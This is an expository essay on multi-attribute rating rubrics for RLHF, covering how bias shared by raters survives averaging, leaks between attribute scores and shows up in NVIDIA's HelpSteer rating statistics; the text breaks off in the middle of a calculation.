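# Multi-attribute rating rubrics as a remedy for bias shared by all raters

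## Shared bias among raters and the idea of rating attributes separately

A multi-attribute rating rubric lists attributes of an AI model's response, such as correctness, coherence, verbosity and safety, for a person to score separately. More commonly, raters give an overall preference, which is a single judgement of which response is better or how good one response is. Language model developers collect and train on both kinds of judgement. NVIDIA has released attribute ratings since 2023 in its HelpSteer datasets.

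Raters on a project normally follow the same written guidelines. If those guidelines favour long answers, for example, all the raters will tend to favour long answers too, and hiring more raters will not correct the bias. Scoring attributes separately might expose the bias and let the developer correct it, which is part of the case for multi-attribute rubrics. But the bias might instead remain in the choice of attributes, their definitions, or the weight the developer gives each one.

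### From ratings to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use ratings to shape a model's behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of responses and train a reward model to predict those judgements for responses that nobody has rated. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

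Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each response a number $r$, and training fits those numbers so that the predicted probability of picking $y$ is

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Their contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking became training data. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, so a single ranking can add a rater's consistent bias to the data many times.

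### What the guidelines contain

Before rating starts, the company buying the data and the vendor supplying the raters agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as "intricate documents with extensive details, corner cases, and priorities". Raters labelling training data for InstructGPT had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The order of priorities alone could therefore determine whether a useful answer containing a false claim wins, however careful the rater is.

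The first HelpSteer dataset shows how much else a rubric can standardize. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, print the guidelines that about 200 raters in the United States used. The guidelines define each attribute and describe what earns a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The raters also saw five example prompts with responses already scored, and candidates took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. These steps are meant to make different people score alike, and they will do so whether or not the definitions are good. Worked examples can also introduce shared bias. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found that crowdworkers copy patterns from such examples into the data they write.

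Raters can also share biases that the guidelines did not create. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, in which longer answers look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. Lambert adds that some biases, such as favouring responses that flatter the user, come from human habits that labelling criteria usually do not cover. Guidelines that omit length or flattery do not correct these biases. In practice it can be hard to tell whether the guidelines created a bias or failed to correct it, but the arithmetic below is the same in both cases.

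### Shared tilt and independent noise

Suppose a response has true quality $q$, and rater $i$ gives it the score

$$x_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $b$ is the shared tilt, an error that pushes every rater's score in the same direction. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is independent rater noise: it differs from rater to rater, averages zero, and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ scores is off by $b$ plus the average of the noise terms. Squaring that and taking the expected value, the cross term vanishes because the noise averages zero, which leaves

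$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the noise term depends on $n$. If the tilt is half a point and the noise is one point ($b = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$), one rater has an expected squared error of 1.25. Three raters reduce it to about 0.58 and a hundred to 0.26, but no number of raters can bring it below 0.25. The tilt accounts for 43% of the error with three raters and 96% with a hundred.

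The large panel also looks more trustworthy than it is. The average of a hundred scores has a standard error of 0.1, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 to either side. That interval is centred half a point away from the true score, so it will almost never contain the true score.

Real raters' errors rarely split this cleanly into one part that everybody shares and another that nobody does. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a more general version. If $V$ is the variance of one rater's error around the common tilt, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the expected squared error becomes

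$$b^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{n}.$$

Now two terms remain however many raters are averaged. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives back the simpler formula. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that if training leaves the individual biases of twelve evaluators correlated at 0.9, averaging their ratings reduces the error from those biases only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their averaged noise still falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The same limit applies to a panel of model judges (language models that rate responses in place of people), because their errors are also correlated.

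Some evidence suggests that human panels behave this way. Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of a given group had each judged toxic or not. Other people, who had not seen those judgements, estimated what share of the group would find each comment toxic. Averaging a few of these estimates cut the error quickly, but the gains soon flattened out, as the formula predicts. The estimators also shared a tendency to guess too low. Because they were predicting other people's opinions, the size of the effect may not carry over to rating AI responses.

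A shared bias that raises every response's score by the same amount cancels when two responses are compared, as Arbuzov notes for leaderboards of models. The bias distorts the comparison when it depends on some feature of the response, such as length. If raters add half a point to long answers, a long answer can beat a better short one. So $b$ is best read as the unearned advantage of one kind of response over another.

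Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow such an advantage through training. They focus on stress among raters, but their algebra applies to any bias in a consistent direction. If the bias raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of response from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the data exactly gives that kind of response an extra 0.12 of reward. In the last step of RLHF, developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the extra reward multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, so the odds would more than triple if $\lambda$ were 0.1. The derivation relies on idealised assumptions and the numbers are illustrative. They leave the size of the effect in real systems as an open question.

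### Why agreement does not reveal the tilt

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls inter-rater agreement the dominant approach to measuring annotation quality, and treats the content validity of the guidelines, roughly whether they cover what they are meant to measure, as a separate matter. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines inter-rater reliability as the extent to which independent raters agree "based on shared rating instructions". If the instructions lead all raters to give the same rating, that therefore counts as agreement.

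The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Imagine two raters who always pick the longer of two responses, with the longer one shown on the left half the time. They agree on every pair, so $P_o = 1$, and $P_e = 0.5$, which makes kappa 1, the highest possible value. It would still be 1 if the longer response were worse in every case, because the true answer appears nowhere in the formula. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, warns accordingly that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. Low agreement is no proof of bad ratings either, since some items are ambiguous.

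Three experts and five crowdworkers, all given the same instructions, rated the 1,600 machine-written summaries in the SummEval benchmark. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the two panels. A single crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and the experts were also consistent with one another, but the correlation between the two panels' averages was at most 0.07. At least one panel must have been measuring something other than what the instructions named, and reliability statistics did not reveal this.

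Both panels had the same instructions, so the instructions do not explain the split. The experts, however, rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Narayanan does not identify the cause of the split or say which panel was right. But the raters in SummEval were already scoring four separate attributes (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), and the panels diverged on all four, so separating the attributes did not by itself ensure that everyone understood them the same way.

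Raters can also agree because they read a word in the same unintended way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. A rater who always uses one of these readings will pass any test of consistency while measuring a different quality from the one the developer intended. If the guidelines lead all the raters to the same reading, the disagreement between them disappears too.

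Quality control can make shared bias worse. Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. This is a sensible way to screen out careless raters, but it also screens out raters who disagree because the researchers' standard is flawed, and researchers can't tell the two groups apart from agreement alone.

### Separate scores and developer-set weights

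The proposed remedy is to ask for several scores instead of one verdict. Each response gets a score $a_k$ on each attribute, and the developer combines them into a single reward,

$$R = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_K a_K,$$

where $w_k$ is the attribute weight, the number that sets how much attribute $k$ counts. Suppose one response scores 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and another scores 3 and 4. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on verbosity, the first response wins by 4 to 3. Raise the verbosity weight to 0.5 and the second wins, 5 to 4.5. At −0.5 the first wins again, 3.5 to 1. The ratings are the same in all three cases. An overall preference involves trade-offs like these too, but the raters make them in their heads, and the developer can neither read them off nor change them without collecting new ratings.

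The original motive for rating attributes separately was to address bias towards length. Wang and colleagues argued that existing open datasets recorded which responses people found helpful but not why, so a model trained on them could learn to favour responses simply for being longer, even when they were unhelpful. In HelpSteer, raters therefore score correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness. SteerLM, the training method in that paper, trains the language model on responses labelled with their attribute scores, rather than combining the scores in a weighted sum. A developer can then request a particular level of each attribute. With either method, the developer rather than the rater decides how to balance the attributes.

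The HelpSteer definitions also show how a shared bias toward length might survive separate ratings. A response earns full marks for correctness only if it is accurate and leaves out no necessary detail. A longer response has more chances to include everything, so the correctness score could still give some credit for length. The definition of coherence has the opposite effect, because it rules out redundant or repeated information. Both definitions are reasonable, but a developer who sets the verbosity weight to zero has not necessarily removed length from the reward. The list of attributes is also a choice, and Wang and colleagues call theirs "not exhaustive".

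Three outcomes are therefore possible, and the evidence can support each of them to a different degree:

- The tilt becomes visible. A separate score shows, for example, that raters were rewarding length, which an overall preference would have hidden.
- The tilt becomes controllable. Changing an attribute's weight changes the trained model's behaviour in the intended direction, without dragging the other attributes along.
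- The tilt moves into the rubric. It persists in which attributes are on the list, how the guidelines define them, or what weights the developer picks. One form of this is leakage, where the tilt enters the score of an attribute it should not affect.

A developer may see a bias in the data, such as a preference for length, and still fail to train it away. A single dataset can also show all three outcomes for different attributes. Its verbosity scores might reveal that raters prefer long answers, and its complexity scores might let the developer adjust how technical the prose is, while its correctness scores are still higher for longer answers because raters count length as completeness.

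## What separate ratings can remove in principle

A small linear model shows when to expect each of these outcomes. Let $q$ be a response's true quality and $\ell$ its length, and suppose the guidelines lead every rater to add 0.3 points per unit of length. With enough raters the independent noise averages out, which leaves an average overall rating of

$$y = q + 0.3\,\ell.$$

Response A has $q = 2$ and $\ell = 3$. Response B is better and shorter, with $q = 2.5$ and $\ell = 1$. A's average rating is 2.9 and B's is 2.8, so the panel prefers the worse response, and adding raters doesn't change that. A longer, worse response wins whenever 0.3 times its extra length exceeds its shortfall in quality, and here 0.6 exceeds 0.5.

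### Clean scores for each attribute

Now suppose the raters score correctness $c$ and length $v$ separately, and the developer computes the reward $R = w_c c + w_v v$. For simplicity, suppose also that quality consists only of correctness. If the separation works perfectly, then $c = q$ and $v = \ell$. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on length, B gets the higher reward, 2.5 to 2. The tilt is gone from every other pair too, because length no longer affects the reward. The developer only needed to know that length deserves no credit, not how large the tilt was. Averaging more raters is also useful again, since independent noise is the only error left.

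The strongest evidence that people can rate separate attributes well comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared experts' overall judgements with simple weighted sums of the same information. The sums nearly always predicted outcomes more accurately. Dawes argued that this is because people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. In one of the studies, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict it.

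The weights did not have to be precise either. When graduate students predicted the grades of other students at the University of Illinois, their predictions correlated at 0.33 with the actual grades. Weighting every piece of information equally raised the correlation to 0.60, and random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51.

One of Dawes's cases closely resembles a rating rubric. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and two sides argued for and against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and all sides accepted it.

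Two things limit how far this carries over to AI responses. Dawes could check the sums against outcomes such as survival and grades, but a developer rarely has anything comparable for a chatbot's answer. His argument also requires that a higher score on an attribute always predict a better outcome, or always a worse one, whatever the other scores are. Length doesn't meet this requirement, because the best length depends on the task. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. A single weight on length, positive or negative, can't reward an answer for being long enough for its task and no longer.

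### Leakage into the correctness score

Suppose instead that the raters' correctness scores already contain the tilt, so that $c = q + 0.3\,\ell$. Raters might treat length as a sign of completeness, or their good impression of a long answer might raise every score they give it (a halo effect). Researchers have measured this general kind of leakage in factuality ratings. A length weight of 0 now leaves the whole tilt in place, even though it looks neutral. A gets 2.9 and B gets 2.8, the same as in the overall ratings.

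A length weight of −0.3 removes the bias, giving A $2.9 - 0.9 = 2$ and B $2.8 - 0.3 = 2.5$. Any weight below −0.05 would rank B above A, but only −0.3 puts every pair in the right order. Too large a penalty creates a bias against long responses. At −1, A scores −0.1, below a worse response with $q = 1.5$ and $\ell = 1$, which scores 0.8.

With more attributes the right penalty depends on all the other weights. If attribute $k$ has weight $w_k$ and leaks $\lambda_k$ points per unit of length, the total credit for one unit of length is

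$$w_v + \sum_k w_k \lambda_k,$$

and the developer has to choose $w_v$ so that this comes to zero. Say correctness leaks 0.3, and coherence leaks −0.1 because its definition penalises repetition. With a weight of 1 on each, the right length weight is −0.2. Doubling the weight on correctness changes it to −0.5. So a developer who tunes the correctness weight and leaves the length weight alone will bring the tilt back.

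The correction also needs a score for length that isn't affected by the response's other qualities. A program can provide one by counting words. Flattery and confident tone can't be counted this way, and other qualities may also affect raters' scores for them.

The robustness that Dawes found does not help much here. It holds when the weights have the right signs, and here the right sign depends on the leak rather than on whether length is good or bad. A developer who thinks users mildly like detail, and so picks a small positive weight, ends up further from the truth than one who picks zero. Some developers give verbosity a negative weight, but this corrects the leak only if the size of the weight matches it.

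### Weights fitted to the overall ratings

A developer who does not know what weights to choose could collect overall ratings alongside the attribute scores and fit the weights that best predict the overall ratings. With clean attribute scores, $y = q + 0.3\,\ell$, so the regression gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3. A again scores 2.9 and B 2.8. The fit would also be perfect on new ratings from the same panel, so testing on held-out data would not reveal the length bias.

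The developer does gain something, which is that the 0.3 is now a visible number. Anyone who recognises it as a bias can set it to zero and get the right order. But this depends on the attribute scores being clean. If correctness leaks $\lambda$ points per unit of length, then

$$y = c + (0.3 - \lambda)\,\ell,$$

and the fitted length weight is only the part of the tilt that has not leaked. With a leak of 0.15, the developer sees 0.15, sets it to zero, and keeps the other 0.15. With a leak of 0.3, the fitted weight is exactly zero, so the raters look unbiased when the correctness scores contain the entire tilt.

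The fit can also show a length bias where none exists. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulation in which preferences depend only on content, while a hidden variable raises both content quality and length. A regression of preference on estimated content quality and length still gave length a weight of about 0.53. The weight would have been zero with an exact measure of content, but length helps predict the quality that an inexact measure misses.

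To see how large this effect can be, let quality and length each have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let unbiased raters score correctness with noise of variance $\tau^2$. The fitted length weight is then

$$\frac{\rho\,\tau^2}{1-\rho^2+\tau^2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ and $\tau^2 = 0.5$, the fitted weight on length is 0.2, although no rater rewards length. Averaging ten raters cuts the noise variance to 0.05 and the fitted weight to about 0.03, whereas a weight that comes from shared tilt would not change. A developer could therefore refit with larger panels and see whether the length weight shrinks.

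Dawes reviewed the same procedure under the name "bootstrapping" (unrelated to the resampling method). A researcher fits a linear model to an expert's judgements and then uses the model in place of the expert, usually with more accurate results. In the Illinois study, the fitted models' predictions correlated at 0.50 with actual grades, against 0.33 for the judges. The usual explanation is that the model keeps the judge's policy and discards the inconsistency. This reduces noise, but a bias that the judge applies every time is part of the policy, so the model keeps it. Equal weights, which were not based on the judges' behaviour, did better still at 0.60.

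### Why ratings alone cannot reveal the leak

The ratings do not contain enough information to estimate the leak and subtract it. Suppose raters give A a correctness score of 2.9 and B a score of 2.8. The true qualities could be 2 and 2.5, with raters adding 0.3 per unit of length. They could also be 2.9 and 2.8, with raters adding nothing, because longer answers really do tend to be more correct. Both accounts imply the same scores for every response, and the same variances and inter-rater agreement. Any other leak $\lambda$ fits equally well, with true quality equal to $c - \lambda\ell$. The ratings therefore cannot show whether a length weight of −0.3 removes a bias, as it would in the first account, or adds one, as it would in the second.

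The second account is plausible, since HelpSteer's guidelines count completeness as part of correctness. A developer could assume that true quality is unrelated to length and remove any correlation between length and the scores, but the correction would then depend on that assumption, and it would penalise answers whose extra length comes from covering more.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this for inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a reward function (what the person values) plus a planner (whatever turns those values into actions, biases included). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any values. Preferring simpler explanations does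 not solve the problem, because a person who pursues a goal well behaves identically to one who pursues the opposite goal by systematically doing the worst thing, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some "normative assumptions" have to come from outside the observations. They study sequential decisions rather than ratings, but $\lambda$ plays the same role here as their planner.

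Knowing the form of the bias helps considerably. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that correctly modelled biases can even make behaviour more informative about what a person values. In the example, a developer who knows that the leak is 0.3 can recover $q$ exactly from $c$ and $\ell$.

### Outside information that could settle it

The most direct way to estimate the leak is to have experts check a sample of responses. If experts verify A and B against references and put their quality at 2 and 2.5, the raters' errors are 0.9 and 0.3, at lengths of 3 and 1. The leak is the slope of error against length, $(0.9 - 0.3)/(3 - 1) = 0.3$. Real scores are noisier, but if the errors and the lengths both have a standard deviation of 1, checking 400 responses estimates the leak to within about 0.1. This only works if the experts do not share the raters' tilt, so giving them the raters' guidelines would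 defeat the purpose.

Another option is to edit responses to change their length but not their quality. Padding B from a length of 1 to 3 with filler should leave its correctness score at 2.8. If the score rises to 3.4, raters are adding 0.3 per unit of length. Comparing naturally long and short answers can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in other ways. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the limiting case, in which two attributes always occur together and no amount of data can separate their effects. When the correlation is strong but not perfect, separating them is possible but takes a lot of data. They therefore recommend deliberately intervening during data collection.

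It is hard to edit one attribute of a response without changing others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used a language model to rewrite responses and found that it also fixed typos and changed other details nobody had asked it to change. They therefore rewrote each response twice. To measure the effect of length, for instance, they would have the model shorten a long response and then lengthen the result, and they would compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so its usual side effects cancel. The estimate is unbiased only if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the attribute under study.

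Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. Both a naive comparison and a single rewrite made the reward model appear to score reviews lower for opening with a vowel, while the double rewrite gave an effect near zero. On widely used reward models, the double rewrite showed much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison did. These tests do not show how far human raters favour length, but human raters could be given the same pairs of rewrites. Somebody would still have to judge whether a lengthened answer had gained content or only words. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses edits in training as well, adding pairs in which one quality that should matter changes and the irrelevant ones stay fixed.

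Developers can also randomise the instructions. Half the raters might use the existing guidelines, and half a version with an added instruction to ignore length when scoring correctness. If correctness scores rise by 0.3 per unit of length in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the change in wording accounts for the 0.2 difference, which is the part of the length effect a developer can most easily fix. The comparison does not show which version is right, or whether the remaining 0.1 reflects a habit the raters share or a real difference in quality. To settle those questions, the developer still needs expert checks or edits.

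How prompts are assigned to raters also matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that when people rate answers to their own prompts, medical experts will tend to ask questions that produce jargon and will also tend to like jargon. Someone analysing the pooled data could conclude that everyone likes it. Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents this. But even an estimate without confounding shows only which qualities affect raters' preferences, not whether they should.

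### Testing whether the scores measure different things

Short of measuring the leak, a developer can at least test whether scores with different names track different attributes. Psychologists have had a standard method for this since Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates the correlations between all the resulting scores. For a rubric, the traits are the attributes and the methods can be different raters, different panels or automated checks. Some correlations from Campbell and Fiske's invented example show how to read the table:

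| What is compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait A with itself, same method (reliability) | 0.89 |
| Trait A by two different methods | 0.57 |
| Traits A and B, same method | 0.51 |
| Traits A and B, different methods | 0.22 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Scores for the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
- Those correlations should exceed the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
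- They should also exceed the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

In the example, traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when measured by the same method and at 0.22 when measured by different methods. The difference suggests that a shared method adds something to both scores. Campbell and Fiske count the halo effect as a case of this.

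In real data, ratings of different attributes often fail badly to measure them separately. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test, although that test was also unreliable, which would have lowered the correlation.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, built such a matrix from the expert ratings in SummEval, treating each of the three experts as a method. The ratings mostly distinguished the attributes, except for coherence and relevance. Each expert's ratings of these two correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the 0.69 to 0.81 between different experts' ratings of either attribute. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been scoring one underlying quality under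 both names, and they recommend reviewing the guidelines. In a further statistical test, a model with four distinct attributes fitted the ratings well, but it also showed a high correlation between coherence and relevance.

Whether the matrix can reveal a shared bias depends on the choice of methods. Campbell and Fiske wanted methods to be as independent as possible, and raters who follow the same guidelines are not independent in that sense. If they all reward length when scoring correctness, their correctness scores agree, and this agreement counts as a success in the matrix. In SummEval, the three experts look fairly consistent when each is treated as a separate method, but the agreement disappears in Narayanan's comparison, which treats the expert panel as one method and the crowdworker panel as another.

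The matrix can also miss a leak that is large enough to reverse rankings. Suppose correctness, coherence and length are truly unrelated, each with variance 1, and length leaks 0.3 into each of the other two scores. Without noise, the correctness and coherence scores correlate at only $0.09/1.09 \approx 0.08$, which is too small to notice. Adding word count to the matrix makes the leak easier to spot, because the correctness score correlates with length at about 0.29, but a real link between length and correctness could produce the same correlation. The matrix works best for finding attributes that have merged, and a good result is only weak evidence that the scores are free of bias.

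### Qualities missing from the rubric

All the corrections so far assume that the source of the bias has its own score. Suppose instead that raters are swayed by assertiveness rather than length, and that the rubric covers only correctness and length. Let A and B have the same qualities as before, 2 and 2.5, and the same length, 2, but let A have an assertiveness of 3 and B an assertiveness of 1. If raters add 0.3 per unit of assertiveness to correctness, the correctness scores are again 2.9 for A and 2.8 for B. Because the length scores are equal, A wins under every positive weight on correctness, whatever the weight on length.

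If assertive answers were also reliably longer, a length penalty could substitute for the missing assertiveness rating. It would remove only the part of the bias that length predicts, and a model trained on the reward could undo even that by learning to write short, assertive answers. Omitting the rating does harm here only because assertiveness biases the correctness scores. Without that bias, assertiveness would drop out of the reward, as length did at the start.

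Even unbiased scores do not help when the rubric leaves out a quality that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues an incomplete list of such qualities. In its model, people's utility rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the optimiser's objective covers only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The paper's first theorem is that if optimisation settles down to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a listed one, which would raise the objective, so the state would not be final.

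Optimising an objective that omits some attributes can still raise utility. In their example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective lists only revenue and engagement, weights them equally, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser gives each of those two about 7.1 and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. Utility therefore falls if the system started at 18 but rises if it started at 10.

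Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited. Full optimisation ends below any given level of utility if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to both utility and cost, every attribute has diminishing returns, and costs do not vanish. The theorem applies to any incomplete list of attributes, however they are weighted.

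The assumption that attributes compete is plausible for a language model, since words used for one thing are not available for another, and an answer that states every claim firmly cannot also express doubt. Unlimited optimisation is less realistic, because developers eventually stop training and usually penalise drift from the starting model. The theorems therefore describe the direction in which training pushes a model rather than where a given model ends up. It is also unclear how bad an omitted quality can get. The first theorem seems the safer guide for rubrics. Training will tend to sacrifice valued qualities that are not on the list and inflate unlisted ones that sway the raters.

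Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two remedies. First, if the optimiser can hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, gains on the listed ones are real gains. The drift penalty roughly approximates this by limiting all changes at once. The second remedy is to keep revising the list. At each stage, the person lists the attributes where a small improvement is currently worth most relative to its cost, and replaces the list before the optimiser has moved far. Utility then rises at each stage, as long as the optimiser does not waste resources. A developer applying this would treat the rubric as temporary and check after each round of training which unlisted qualities have changed.

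## What the HelpSteer ratings show

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets provide real scores in which to look for these problems. The published statistics show how closely the attributes correlate and how much raters agree, and the published guidelines show what raters were told to do. The rated responses come from 2023 and 2024 models, which were far weaker than today's, so the figures may not apply to current models.

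### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

For the first dataset, Wang and colleagues gathered 10,459 prompts. The annotation vendor Scale AI wrote about half, and the rest came from templates. Many tasks involved summarising, rewriting or answering questions about a supplied text. One NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt, and 37,120 rated responses remained after quality checks. Raters scored each response without comparing it with the others. Each response had only one rater, so nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement from this dataset or tell a rater's random errors from real differences between responses.

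The second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), changed nearly every part of this process. It contains 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, which included several generations of NVIDIA models, the open model Mixtral and human writers. About 1,000 raters in the United States took part. At least three scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, so that the scores would reflect the difference between them.

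Both datasets have the same five scales, each running from 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response.
- Correctness covers factual accuracy and whether the response does everything the prompt asked.
- Coherence covers clarity, consistency and freedom from repetition.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert.
- Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer to a long and detailed one.

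A higher score is better on the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scales. On complexity and verbosity, the score only describes the response, and the developer decides whether a higher score is better.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines also included a sixth rating, a pass or fail for safety. A response failed if it contained harmful or illegal content, stereotypes or any curse word. This rating is not among the five released attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, notes that the project excluded unsafe content from the data. Safety therefore worked as a filter, and developers who use the released scores have no safety attribute to weight.

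### Which attributes go with helpfulness

The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and its slope, which is how many points higher helpfulness tends to be when the attribute is one point higher. The slopes are calculated from published figures. Each is the correlation times the standard deviation of helpfulness, divided by the standard deviation of the attribute.

| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Slope, HelpSteer | Slope, HelpSteer2 |
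|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

For the first dataset, Wang and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts helpfulness from the other four attributes. Together these explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, but correctness alone explains $0.8525^2 = 72.7\%$. The other three add only about 0.3 percentage points, so the regression gives little support for breaking helpfulness into four parts. All four contributions are statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even tiny effects would be significant. The unexplained 27% could come from random error, qualities missing from the list, or nonlinear effects, and single ratings aren't enough to determine how much is due to each.

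The correlations and slopes sometimes moved in opposite directions. Coherence became less correlated with helpfulness, yet a one-point difference in coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness than before. This fits the HelpSteer2 paper's explanation that stronger models made nearly all the responses coherent (the average rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4), so coherence varied less and could explain less of the variation in helpfulness.

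The slope for complexity rose from 0.28 to 0.33, even though its correlation with helpfulness fell. The correlation fell because complexity varied less in the second dataset while helpfulness varied more. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues take the lower correlation as a sign that complexity influenced the raters less. The slopes are not causal effects, since an expert-sounding response may also be better in other ways, but they give no reason to think that raters had become less impressed by complex language. Verbosity was the only one of the four attributes whose correlation and slope both fell.

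### Why correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide

In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. The correlation between the two rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2, but part of that rise is statistical. HelpSteer2 drew on a wider range of models, and the standard deviation of correctness grew from 0.99 to 1.27. If the relationship in HelpSteer had stayed the same, the larger spread alone would have raised the correlation to about 0.90. The released HelpSteer2 scores are also averages over several raters, which removes some noise.

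The very high correlation still needs explaining. One possibility is that helpfulness really does depend on correctness. A wrong answer is rarely useful, and Wang and colleagues suggest that once all the responses are coherent, accuracy determines which are helpful.

The definitions also overlap, because correctness here mostly means doing the task, which is hard to distinguish from being helpful. Full marks for correctness require that the task be "completely done", and full marks for helpfulness require a response "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request. A response that ignores the request gets 0 for both. In the worked example printed with the first dataset, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one response copies the passage's first sentence. Although this response contains nothing that the passage contradicts, the model ratings give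 it only 1 out of 4 for correctness, along with 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence.

A third possibility is a halo effect. The agreement figures give a rough way to look for this. In the final HelpSteer2 data, two raters agree on helpfulness with a kappa of 0.79, and on correctness with almost the same. Treat this as the correlation between two raters' scores. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two separate panels of three raters should then correlate at

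$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92.$$

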